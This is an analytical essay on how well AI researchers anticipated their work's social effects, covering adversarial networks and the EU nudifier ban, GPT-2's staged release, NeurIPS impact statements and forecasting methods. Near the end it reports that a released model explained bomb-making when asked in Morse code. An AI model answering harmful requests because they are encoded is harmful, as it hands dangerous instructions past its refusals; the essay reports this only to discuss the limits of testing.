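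GPT-2 was a transformer that OpenAI trained to predict the next word on web pages. OpenAI's researchers wanted to show that such a model would learn tasks like translation and summarising without being trained specifically for them, although it did some of them badly. The company announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full version because it feared misuse, and many researchers accused it of seeking publicity.

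| | Feasibility | Use | Timing | Scale | Social effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, 1986 | Shown on toy problems | Learning in machines, and clues about the brain | No forecast; about 10 years to cheque reading | Not foreseen | Not discussed |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Shown | Recognising images, then video | No dates; under a year to photo search | Gains from more data and faster chips foreseen | Not discussed |
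| Adversarial networks, 2014 | Shown on tiny pictures | None named | No forecast; about 5 years to an app that faked nudes | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Transformer, 2017 | Shown for translation and grammar | Translation, images, audio and video; chatbots missed | No forecast; over 5 years to ChatGPT | Gains from size noticed, but not how far they would go | Not discussed |
| Human preferences, 2017 | Shown in games and simulations | Teaching goals that are hard to define | "In the long run"; over 5 years to ChatGPT | Cost of human feedback estimated | Misaligned AI feared |
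| GPT-2, 2019 | Shown, though often weakly | Writing, programming and chatbots, from early use | Dates thought hard to predict; under 4 years to ChatGPT | Larger models expected | Fake news and spam feared |

The researchers were right about feasibility because they had already built what they described. They usually named a sensible first use, but the most important product, ChatGPT, combined much larger models with all of these results except adversarial networks. To predict ChatGPT from any one paper, someone would have had to predict several others too. People working on one of the 50 advances behind a missile faced the same difficulty.

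The empty boxes for social effect are weaker evidence of what researchers expected, because they may have foreseen effects that they left out. Conference papers have strict page limits, and reviewers mostly wanted to know whether the method worked. NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, first required authors to discuss social effects in 2020.

### From adversarial networks to a ban on "nudifiers"

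In December 2026 the European Union banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Adversarial networks are part of the history of these systems, so we can ask when someone could have foreseen the harm.

The 2014 paper contains one clue in its mathematics. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the best possible detector should give a picture this probability of being real:

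*D* = *p*(real) / (*p*(real) + *p*(fake))

Here *p*(real) is how common that picture is among real pictures, and *p*(fake) is how common it is among generated ones. If it is three times as common among the real ones, the answer is 75%. If the generator reaches its ideal of matching the real pictures exactly, the answer is always 50%, and even the best detector can only guess. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, but a reader in 2014 could still have inferred that software for spotting fakes might not be a lasting defence.

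To foresee fake nudes, a reader would have needed to guess that the tiny, blurred faces would become realistic, that users would learn to control what the network produced, and that some of them would use it for sexual images. The last guess was the easiest, since people had been pasting celebrities' heads onto naked bodies with ordinary photo software for years. Controlling the output was the first extension the researchers listed. Realism was the hard part in 2014, but it improved every year. Brundage and colleagues showed this with a row of faces from successive papers, and by 2017 the best were nearly indistinguishable from photographs.

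By the end of 2016, other researchers had published a general method, based on adversarial networks, for turning one kind of picture into another, such as a sketch into a photograph. By then the harm was probably foreseeable to anyone who knew both the technology and how people abuse each other online. Few people did, because neither machine learning researchers nor those who worked with victims of harassment had much reason to study the other's field.

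Recognizing the harm took no foresight after late 2017, when Reddit users began putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos. Most of their software relied on autoencoders, networks that learn to compress a face and rebuild it, although versions with an adversarial part soon followed. DeepNude, an app that used the 2016 method to "undress" women in photographs, appeared in June 2019. Its creator withdrew it within days, but copies kept circulating. The company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online that year and classed 96% as non-consensual pornography.

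Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture in many small steps, then largely replaced adversarial networks. From August 2022, anyone could download a good one. According to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026), European lawmakers agreed to ban nudifier apps after a global outcry over nudes produced by Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. In the European Parliament's announcement of the vote, *AI Act* (2026), Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through, said the victims were overwhelmingly women.

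The ban began to apply on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It also covers systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

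The ban came twelve and a half years after the 2014 paper, and the harm was public knowledge for the last nine of those years. Some governments acted sooner against people who share the images. Virginia did so in 2019, and the United States passed a federal law in 2025. But the delay in dealing with the tools themselves was mostly a failure to act. As Collingridge would have predicted, waiting made the tools harder to control, because the capability spread from a few amateur programs in 2018 to a chatbot on a major social network by 2026.

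Withholding the 2014 paper on adversarial networks might not have helped. Autoencoders and diffusion models came from different lines of research, and either could have led to similar abuse without it. Someone who foresaw the harm in 2014 could still have been wrong to think that this paper mattered to it.

### The 2018 report on malicious use

Brundage and colleagues tried to foresee misuse systematically. They held a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 and published their report a year later, with 26 authors from universities, companies and campaign groups. They listed 19 kinds of attack across digital, physical and political security.

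The report's accuracy is hard to judge. Its authors considered technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years, which suggests a deadline of early 2023. But a University of Cambridge press release, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, described forecasts for the next decade, and Gizmodo's *New Report on AI Risks Paints a Grim Future* gave the period as five to ten years. The authors also stated no probabilities and said that the scenarios were not definitive forecasts.

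The outcomes below come mainly from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks.

| Misuse named in 2018 | Situation by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Personalised phishing, impersonation and other fraud | Well documented |
| Using AI to find software flaws and attack computers | Criminals and state-linked groups do it |
| Surveillance to suppress dissent | Visual recognition already used to persecute minorities by 2023 |
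| Fake news and personalised propaganda | Documented, but not widespread |
| Terrorist attacks with autonomous drones, robots or hacked cars | Not common |

Brundage and colleagues predicted that AI would be used for fraud and hacking, though they knew of no publicly documented attack that had used it. They were also right about how it would help. Criminals used to have to choose between sending one crude message to millions of people and researching a few victims carefully, and the paper argued that AI would let them do careful research on a large scale. It also suggested that an attacker would no longer need to speak the victim's language.

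These forecasts were fairly cautious, however. Phishing, propaganda and surveillance were already common, and the people behind them were likely to adopt better tools. In a survey the paper cites, 62% of people at a computer security conference expected attacks using AI within a year. With 19 attacks on the list, some were also likely to happen.

The physical forecasts were the least successful. In one scenario, a cleaning robot with a bomb inside rolls into a Berlin ministry, recognises the finance minister and explodes. Software is easy to copy, whereas a terrorist has to buy each robot and build each bomb. Kott and Perconti also found that military forecasts were weakest on physical technologies.

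The report's clearest miss was sexual abuse. Its authors knew about face-swapped pornography, which appeared while they were writing, but they treated it as an early sign that people would stop believing what they saw on video. They overlooked the abuse more than they failed to predict it. None of the 19 attacks involves sexual images. The three areas of security probably contributed to this, because humiliating a private person does not threaten a computer network, a building or an election. By 2026 such images were well documented, while political manipulation, which the report discussed at length, was not yet widespread.

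They deliberately left out some other effects, including mass unemployment, accidents and races between developers, so it would be unfair to count those as failures of foresight.

*Generative AI Misuse* (2024) describes earlier foresight exercises, including this one, as broad in scope and focused on potential risks. Breadth helps avoid missing a whole category of misuse, but officials with limited budgets also need to know which misuse will be the most common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little systematic data on how common or severe AI-enabled crimes are, so the most common misuse is hard to identify even in hindsight.

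### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's forecast about GPT-2 was more specific. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and fill social media with abuse. OpenAI therefore released the smallest of four versions in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Meanwhile, its staff watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate groups.

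Solaiman and colleagues found very little misuse. People on the forums had discussed it, but interest had fallen by mid-May, and those who were interested seemed to know little about machine learning. The researchers thought press coverage had prompted most of the discussion. They warned that they could not see what governments and skilled criminals were doing.

The fear of misuse was reasonable for this line of research, though mostly unwarranted for GPT-2 itself, which still needed a lot of human supervision to write convincing messages reliably. Solaiman and colleagues expected somebody to offer an easy way to produce text on a large scale, which would let unskilled people misuse language models, but said it was hard to predict when. OpenAI began selling access to a much larger model in 2020 and released ChatGPT in 2022. By 2023, people had started using language models to automate fraud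 and design malware, as *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* mentions. The forecast was right about the use, though a few years early. It was less accurate about fake news, which had attracted most of the attention.

The delay may also have prevented some misuse, which would make the warning partly self-defeating in Merton's sense. But this seems unlikely to explain much, because two Brown University graduates published their own copy of the model in August 2019, partly to show how easy it was, and no wave of abuse followed that or the full release in November. The caution did have some influence, since a student in Munich who had planned to publish another copy changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

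Solaiman and colleagues anticipated benefits better than most researchers because they waited to see how people used the smaller versions of GPT-2. Within nine months of the first release, people had used the model to complete computer code, correct grammar, write poetry, run games and power chatbots. Programming and conversation later became two of the biggest uses of language models. They only hinted at cheating at school, later one of the most common complaints about ChatGPT, by mentioning that the education system may need to detect machine-written text.

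A staged release therefore worked fairly well for discovering uses but less well for testing danger. The harmlessness of small models is weak evidence that much more capable ones are safe, and the people most likely to do serious damage were the hardest to observe.

### Older visions of thinking machines

Long before these papers, a few people made much larger claims about AI. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play his imitation game well. He expected that after five minutes of typed conversation, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the computer from a person. A good home computer had about a billion binary digits of memory in 2000, so Turing was right about the hardware, but no program could pass the test. In a 2024 experiment, people who had chatted with GPT-4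 for five minutes took it for a human 54% of the time. His forecast came true more than twenty years late, on machines with far more memory than he thought necessary. In a 1952 radio discussion, he guessed that it would be at least a hundred years before a computer could pass a harder test with no questions barred.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They could not in 1985 and still cannot, although his claim looks much less absurd now than it did in 1985. Also in 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

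Good's date was wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on it. The argument is a conditional forecast, like Szilard's patent. People can now begin to test it, because AI systems do some of the research that goes into new AI systems.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces similar ideas back to the historian Henry Adams. Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling, extended the pattern to human thought, and concluded in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. That date is quite close to the recent boom in AI, but only by luck, because coal output gives no reason to expect computers to think. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that superhuman intelligence was inevitable, and that the process leading to it was unpredictable and unimportant. Ten years later he added that people would race to build it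 because the advantage would be so great. This was one of the better forecasts of social effect, since companies and governments now say they are in such a race.

These writers took AI's effects on society seriously but had little idea how anyone would build the machines, whereas the founding researchers knew how their machines worked and seldom discussed society. Visionaries with technical knowledge still predicted the wrong dates, including Simon, who knew as much about AI in 1965 as almost anyone alive. Fisher and Severini argue that people who disagree about AI's future mostly disagree about how technology changes over time, and much less about the technology itself. If they are right, an expert in neural networks has no special authority on the dates.

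Being right about the direction is worth something, but a person who acted on Simon's date would have wasted a career preparing for 1985.

### Whether older history applies to AI

Most of the evidence on foresight comes from physics, medicine and weapons. There are four main reasons to doubt that it applies to AI, and each has a reply.

AI research seems to reach the public faster than earlier research did. The transformer and the preferences paper took between five and six years to reach ChatGPT, and AlexNet took months to reach Google's photo search. Earlier computing research took 10 to 15 years, and the research studied in TRACES took even longer. Shorter lags should make forecasting easier, since less can happen before the research is used.

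Part of this difference is an illusion, however. Any 2017 paper that people already call foundational took at most nine years to become so, and people don't yet include the 2017 papers that will first matter in 2040. The lags also depend on where the count begins, as they did for the electrocardiogram. If the history of ChatGPT starts with the 1986 paper on backpropagation, the lag is 36 years, longer than most in TRACES.

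A second difference is that the same companies often do the research and sell the product. The transformer's inventors worked at Google, which had a translation service and a search engine, so they were even closer to possible uses than Bromberg's laser physicists. But OpenAI released the first hugely popular chatbot, even though Google had the transformer, the chips, the money and the users. Working for such a company helps researchers see how their work could be used in its existing products, but this helps less when the impact comes from a new product. Companies also have reasons to keep their expectations secret, as Szilard did.

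Third, one method has many uses. Brundage and colleagues compare AI with human intelligence, which people can use for good or bad ends in almost any activity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new method has 50 possible uses, each with an independent 10% chance of becoming important. The chance that at least one does is 99.5% (1 − 0.9⁵⁰), but someone who names five of them has only a 41% chance of including an important one. Lasers and electricity also had many uses, so AI differs from them only in degree, but the speed at which people can try those uses is new. Factory owners took decades to switch to electric motors, while people found several uses for GPT-2 within months.

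The strongest reason for doubt is that AI now does part of AI research, which strengthens Popper's argument. If AI triples the pace of discovery, the next five years will bring as many discoveries as fifteen would have at the old pace, and forecasting five years ahead will be about as hard as forecasting fifteen used to be. Simple extrapolation would also fail more often, as it did in 2026 for open problems in mathematics. No earlier field offers a good comparison, because even tools that helped people make better tools, such as microscopes, did not suggest the experiments.

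However, research is only the first of several steps. People still adopt products, and institutions still respond, at closer to their old speed. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2018 that other researchers often reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks. But the EU's ban on face-swapped pornography began to apply nine years after the first examples appeared. Past lags are therefore a poor guide to when the next technical advance in AI will come, and probably a better guide to how long laws, schools and employers will take to adjust to it.

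## Asking researchers to anticipate the effects of their own work

AI's founding researchers seldom discussed social effects in their papers, partly because nobody asked them to. In 2020 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference began requiring such discussion. The requirement lasted only a year, but it produced 1,898 written attempts at foresight, one for each accepted paper, including papers that have since been forgotten. Other people have developed more elaborate ways of thinking about a technology's future, such as expert panels and experiments on imaginary machines. Some of these methods clearly help people think of more possible effects, but it is much harder to find out whether those effects happen.

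### The NeurIPS impact statements

The organisers required a section, outside the page limit, on the ethical aspects of the work and its future consequences for society, both good and bad. Authors could write "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application. This exempted much foundational research, although such research can have the largest effects; the inventors of the transformer, for example, could have described their work as general.

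*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed all 1,898 statements. About 10% effectively opted out, rising to 25% for theory papers. The average statement was 169 words long, and the shortest was two. Statements contained an average of 4.6 words meaning "positive" and 3.6 meaning "negative", though counting words is a crude way to measure what people thought.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) identifies the themes in 300 of the statements, picked at random. A statement could have several themes.

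| Theme | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and productivity | 6% |
| Media, especially fake news | 6% |

The most common theme, efficiency, is mainly a technical quality. Some authors wrote that their method was faster without explaining who would benefit. Most of the other themes were already well-known concerns about AI. About 64% of the statements mentioned who might be affected, often just by naming a field such as healthcare.

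Only 31 of the 300 statements mentioned timing, and they rarely went beyond distinguishing immediate effects from those in "the long run". Many of the predictions were also too vague to be wrong. One paper warned that any reinforcement learning method might have military uses and that "our work is no exception". This is true, but it applies equally to thousands of other papers. If 19% of all the statements mentioned privacy, as in the sample, an official worried about privacy would have about 360 papers to go through and would still have to work out which few mattered.

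The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on the ethical analysis. The paper listed fraudulent academic essays as a possible misuse, along with fake news and phishing, more than two years before ChatGPT made such essays a common complaint. So a careful statement could contain real foresight. But the analysis concentrated on misuse, fairness and energy use. Emotional dependence on chatbots, which later became a serious concern, fits under none of these.

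Most authors put in far less effort. In a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to the conference, the majority had spent less than two hours on their statement. They had little reason to spend longer, because the organisers had said they would not reject a paper solely for its statement. The requirement also came too late to change most of the research. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that many projects were already well advanced when the organisers announced it.

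In 2021 the organisers replaced the separate section with a checklist, which included a question about whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. Authors could choose where to do so. Any discussion now counted towards the page limit. The organisers allowed an extra page, but Ashurst and colleagues note that authors could use it for something else. They also think that one year of impact statements, written with little guidance, was not enough to judge what such statements could achieve.

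The requirement probably got more people to write about social effects, since an earlier analysis of influential machine learning papers had found such discussion extremely rare. Somebody would have to audit the statements, as others have audited old technology forecasts, to find out whether their predictions were right. The statements would be unusually well suited to an audit because nobody selected the papers for having turned out to matter. But the auditor would have to discard a great many statements as too vague, and check whether the specific warnings came true more often for the papers that included them than for similar papers that did not.

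### Why researchers rarely look ahead

For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American universities about the unintended consequences of their research. Nine of them had released systems to the public. The interviewees generally thought it important to consider such consequences but rarely did so. The invitation explained that the project was about helping researchers anticipate consequences, so people who cared about the subject may have been more likely to accept, and computer scientists in general may consider consequences even less often.

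The interviewees had no formal method for anticipating consequences, and universities rewarded them for making fast progress and publishing. These obstacles need different remedies. A better method would help researchers who want to anticipate consequences but don't know how, but it would do little for those who expect others to publish first if they take the time. NeurIPS offered little guidance and almost no reward, so its experience can't show which obstacle matters more.

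Researchers may also foresee a harm and feel unable to prevent it. Do and colleagues mention another interview study, in which contributors to open-source deepfake software felt they could not control what people did with it.

### Expert panels in rounds

The Delphi method of questioning experts in rounds could give researchers a more formal way to look ahead. For a new research result, the organisers might proceed like this:

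1. Recruit people who know different parts of the path from research to impact, such as engineers, likely users and people who study crime.
2. Ask each of them, separately, what the result might lead to.
3. Combine the answers into a list, and ask everyone how likely each effect is and when it might happen.
4. Send everyone the median and, without names, the reasons that people gave for unusually high or low answers.
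5. Let them revise, and repeat until the answers stop changing much.

There is some evidence that the Delphi method improves accuracy. The psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. But in many of these experiments, students estimated facts they could have looked up in an almanac, which is very different from foreseeing the effects of a discovery. Most of the forecasts in the RAND Corporation's 1964 Delphi study were wrong.

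Readers can easily mistake agreement among experts for accuracy. If three experts expect a technology in 2030, 2040 and 2060, and the first and last move to 2040 after seeing the median, the panel looks much more certain even though its central forecast hasn't changed. The two who moved may have learned something from the others' reasons, or they may just have gone along with the group.

### Scenario planning

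Scenario planners work out several different futures instead of trying to identify the most likely one. Royal Dutch Shell made the method famous in the early 1970s by considering a sharp rise in oil prices before one happened. Suppose an education ministry wants to prepare for AI tutors:

1. It chooses a decision that the exercise should inform, such as how many teachers to train.
2. It separates what is nearly certain, such as the number of children who will start school in three years, from what is uncertain.
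3. It picks the two uncertainties that matter most, perhaps whether AI tutors teach better than people and whether parents accept them.
4. It combines these into four futures and writes a short account of each.
5. It checks how its plans would work in all four, and decides which early signs would suggest that one of them was arriving.

This should make it harder to overlook the future in which AI tutors teach well and parents reject them. However, detailed stories can also distort people's judgement of what is likely. At a forecasting conference in 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some participants how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would break off. The second group's typical answer was about three times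 as high, although two events together can't be more likely than either one.

Tetlock found a similar problem when he asked political experts to work through scenarios for the future of particular countries. Afterwards, many gave competing outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. If someone gives each of four incompatible futures a 40% chance, the total is 160%, so some of the estimates must be too high. The scenarios led the experts to take more possibilities seriously but made their probability estimates worse. The method is therefore better suited to testing plans than to producing forecasts.

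### Official technology assessment

From the early 1970s until 1995, the US Congress had its own agency for studying the effects of technology, the Office of Technology Assessment. A congressional committee usually requested a study, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, decided whether to approve it. The staff then assembled an advisory panel that included people with opposing interests, commissioned research, held workshops and sent drafts to outside reviewers. The final report gave Congress several options and described the likely effects of each, but did not recommend one.

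The agency produced about 750 reports and other studies before Congress stopped funding it. Supporters say its work on the Social Security Administration's plans to buy computers saved the government hundreds of millions of dollars. If so, the agency helped people make a better decision, but that doesn't show it could predict the effects of new research. Reports that compare options are also hard to score, because nobody sees what would have happened under the options Congress didn't choose.

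This kind of assessment avoids some of the problems at NeurIPS, because the staff had time to do it properly and their careers did not depend on the technology. But a study could take a year or two, and a committee first had to notice that a subject was worth studying. An agency like this could not have assessed 1,898 new papers a year.

### Longer lists of harms

A language model can read that many papers. Someone describes the research to it and asks who might use the result, misuse it or be harmed by it, and a person then reviews the answers. Rock Yuren Pang, who worked on the interviews with computer scientists, later helped build BLIP, a program that uses a language model to collect harmful consequences of past technologies from online articles. In tests, 15 researchers could list a substantially larger number and variety of consequences with BLIP than by relying on their own knowledge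 or searching online.

That is good evidence that the program produces more ideas. The tests could not show whether the ideas were right, because the consequences of the researchers' current projects had not happened yet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher lists 10 harms and 3 of them eventually occur. With a program's help, the researcher lists 40, and 5 occur. The longer list includes two more real harms, but the share of its entries that come true falls from 30% to 12.5%. Whether the longer list is better depends on how much work it takes to check each entry.

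People often confuse evidence that an exercise changes the explanations participants give with evidence that it makes those explanations more accurate. In a premortem, for example, a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the technique, wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. But the 1989 experiments he relied on compared the explanations people gave and did not test whether they were correct.

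Language models also make mistakes that a reviewer has to catch. RAND researchers had models write most of the first draft of their 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The researchers found citations to papers that did not exist, outdated information, and claims more confident than their sources. They could correct these errors by checking the sources, but nobody can check a list of future harms that way. A fairer test would be to give a model papers published after its knowledge cutoff, ask it to list likely harms, and compare the list with what happened several years later.

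### Experiments on imaginary technologies

Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose simulating a technology that does not exist yet and measuring how people behave with it, which a list of possible effects can't show. Researchers recruit participants, randomly assign them to different versions of the imagined technology or the rules around it, and compare the results. Participants might read a short description of the technology or experience it through a virtual reality headset. The aim is to gather this evidence before a technology becomes entrenched, at the stage when Collingridge thought people knew too little to control it.

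The three researchers had already done this with driverless cars. In surveys they published from 2016, people wanted other people's cars to save as many lives as possible in an unavoidable crash, but preferred to buy cars that put passengers first. The team's later online experiment, the Moral Machine, collected over 40 million decisions about who a car should spare. Other researchers studied cooperation between people and machines using the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if they cooperate. People cheated cooperative machines more often than they cheated other people, apparently because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine.

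Rahwan and colleagues argue that such studies have proved relevant. The research on driverless cars contributed to public debate and policy recommendations, and many people now deal with software agents that act for someone else. This shows that the questions were worth asking, but not that the answers were accurate. Researchers could test their accuracy by comparing how people treated the simulated machines with how they treat the real ones.

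The researcher still has to imagine the right problem. Early complaints about driverless taxis in San Francisco were that they blocked fire engines. In 2023 California suspended one company's permits after its car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Neither dispute was about whom a car should choose to hit. Rahwan and colleagues also suggest that experiments before social media existed might have revealed its effects on self-esteem and political anger. That is possible, but we know to look for those effects because they have since become well known. Someone designing the experiment in 1995 would also have had to guess what social media would be like.

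They accept that the method has serious validity problems. Participants may be bad at imagining how they would behave in an unfamiliar future, since people often mispredict their feelings even in familiar situations. Researchers also hope the results will become more relevant as the imagined technology becomes real, whereas the results of ordinary experiments tend to become less relevant as the world changes. But the technology may turn out differently or never arrive.

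The method seems most promising for questions about what people will accept. Companies and regulators failed to anticipate the public's objections to genetically modified food in the 1990s. Researchers could have used surveys and experiments in the 1980s to look for these objections directly, without predicting which crops would succeed. Researchers did poll people about some uses of nanotechnology before those uses were possible.

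### Preparation instead of prediction

Critics think that asking researchers to predict the effects of their work produces either guesswork or paperwork. Some have questioned whether computer scientists have the skills to do it, and whether the results would be closer to "speculative fiction". The many short impact statements at NeurIPS suggest that the worry about paperwork was also justified. Routine statements might even do harm if people take them as proof that somebody has considered the risks.

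A common reply is that the purpose is to be prepared, which does not require accurate predictions. RAND's review applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence, comparing forecasts to the scenarios used by defence planners, who prepare for an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. The review also suggests deciding in advance which developments would make officials reconsider their plans, such as AI systems completing weeks-long software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research.

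The reply is partly right. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million of damage if a certain harm occurred. It is worth taking if the chance of the harm is above 2%, so an official only needs to know which side of 2% it is on. But a good brainstorming session might produce a list of 200 such harms. If their chances average 1%, preparing for all of them would cost $200 million and prevent an expected $100 million of damage. So officials still need some ability to tell likely harms from unlikely ones, and this matters more as lists get longer.

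RAND's researchers warn that people can use the risk of catastrophe to justify almost any amount of spending on precautions, while the losses, such as inventions that nobody pursues, are hard to see. They prefer measures that would help in many different futures, such as hiring people who can test AI systems. Such measures avoid paying separately for each imagined harm, but they work less well for harms that need a specific remedy, such as a law against making sexual images of people without their consent.

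The review also found that forecasters lack much of what they need to do better. Nobody can score forecasts of artificial general intelligence until it arrives, companies' models quickly become too capable for the tests used to measure them, and few outsiders have checked the most influential forecasting models. The gap most relevant to research impact is in modeling how AI capabilities affect society. The review found no such models with validated parameters, and it recommends collecting better data on how companies adopt AI and involving more economists.

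*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities that more than 100 scientists and officials helped draw up, identifies similar problems. Scenario analysis, Delphi panels and related methods were not yet widely used to assess AI risks, although engineers in fields such as nuclear safety and aviation had long used such techniques. Measurements of AI risk were also generally imprecise and hard to repeat.

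Even developers who can test a finished system often miss what it can do. In one case, people discovered only after a model's release that it would consistently explain how to build a bomb when asked in Morse code. *The Singapore Consensus* suggests starting with small, controlled trials and gradually expanding them, as drug companies do, so that unexpected effects appear while few people are exposed. This may work for a product, but researchers can't run a small trial of a published idea.
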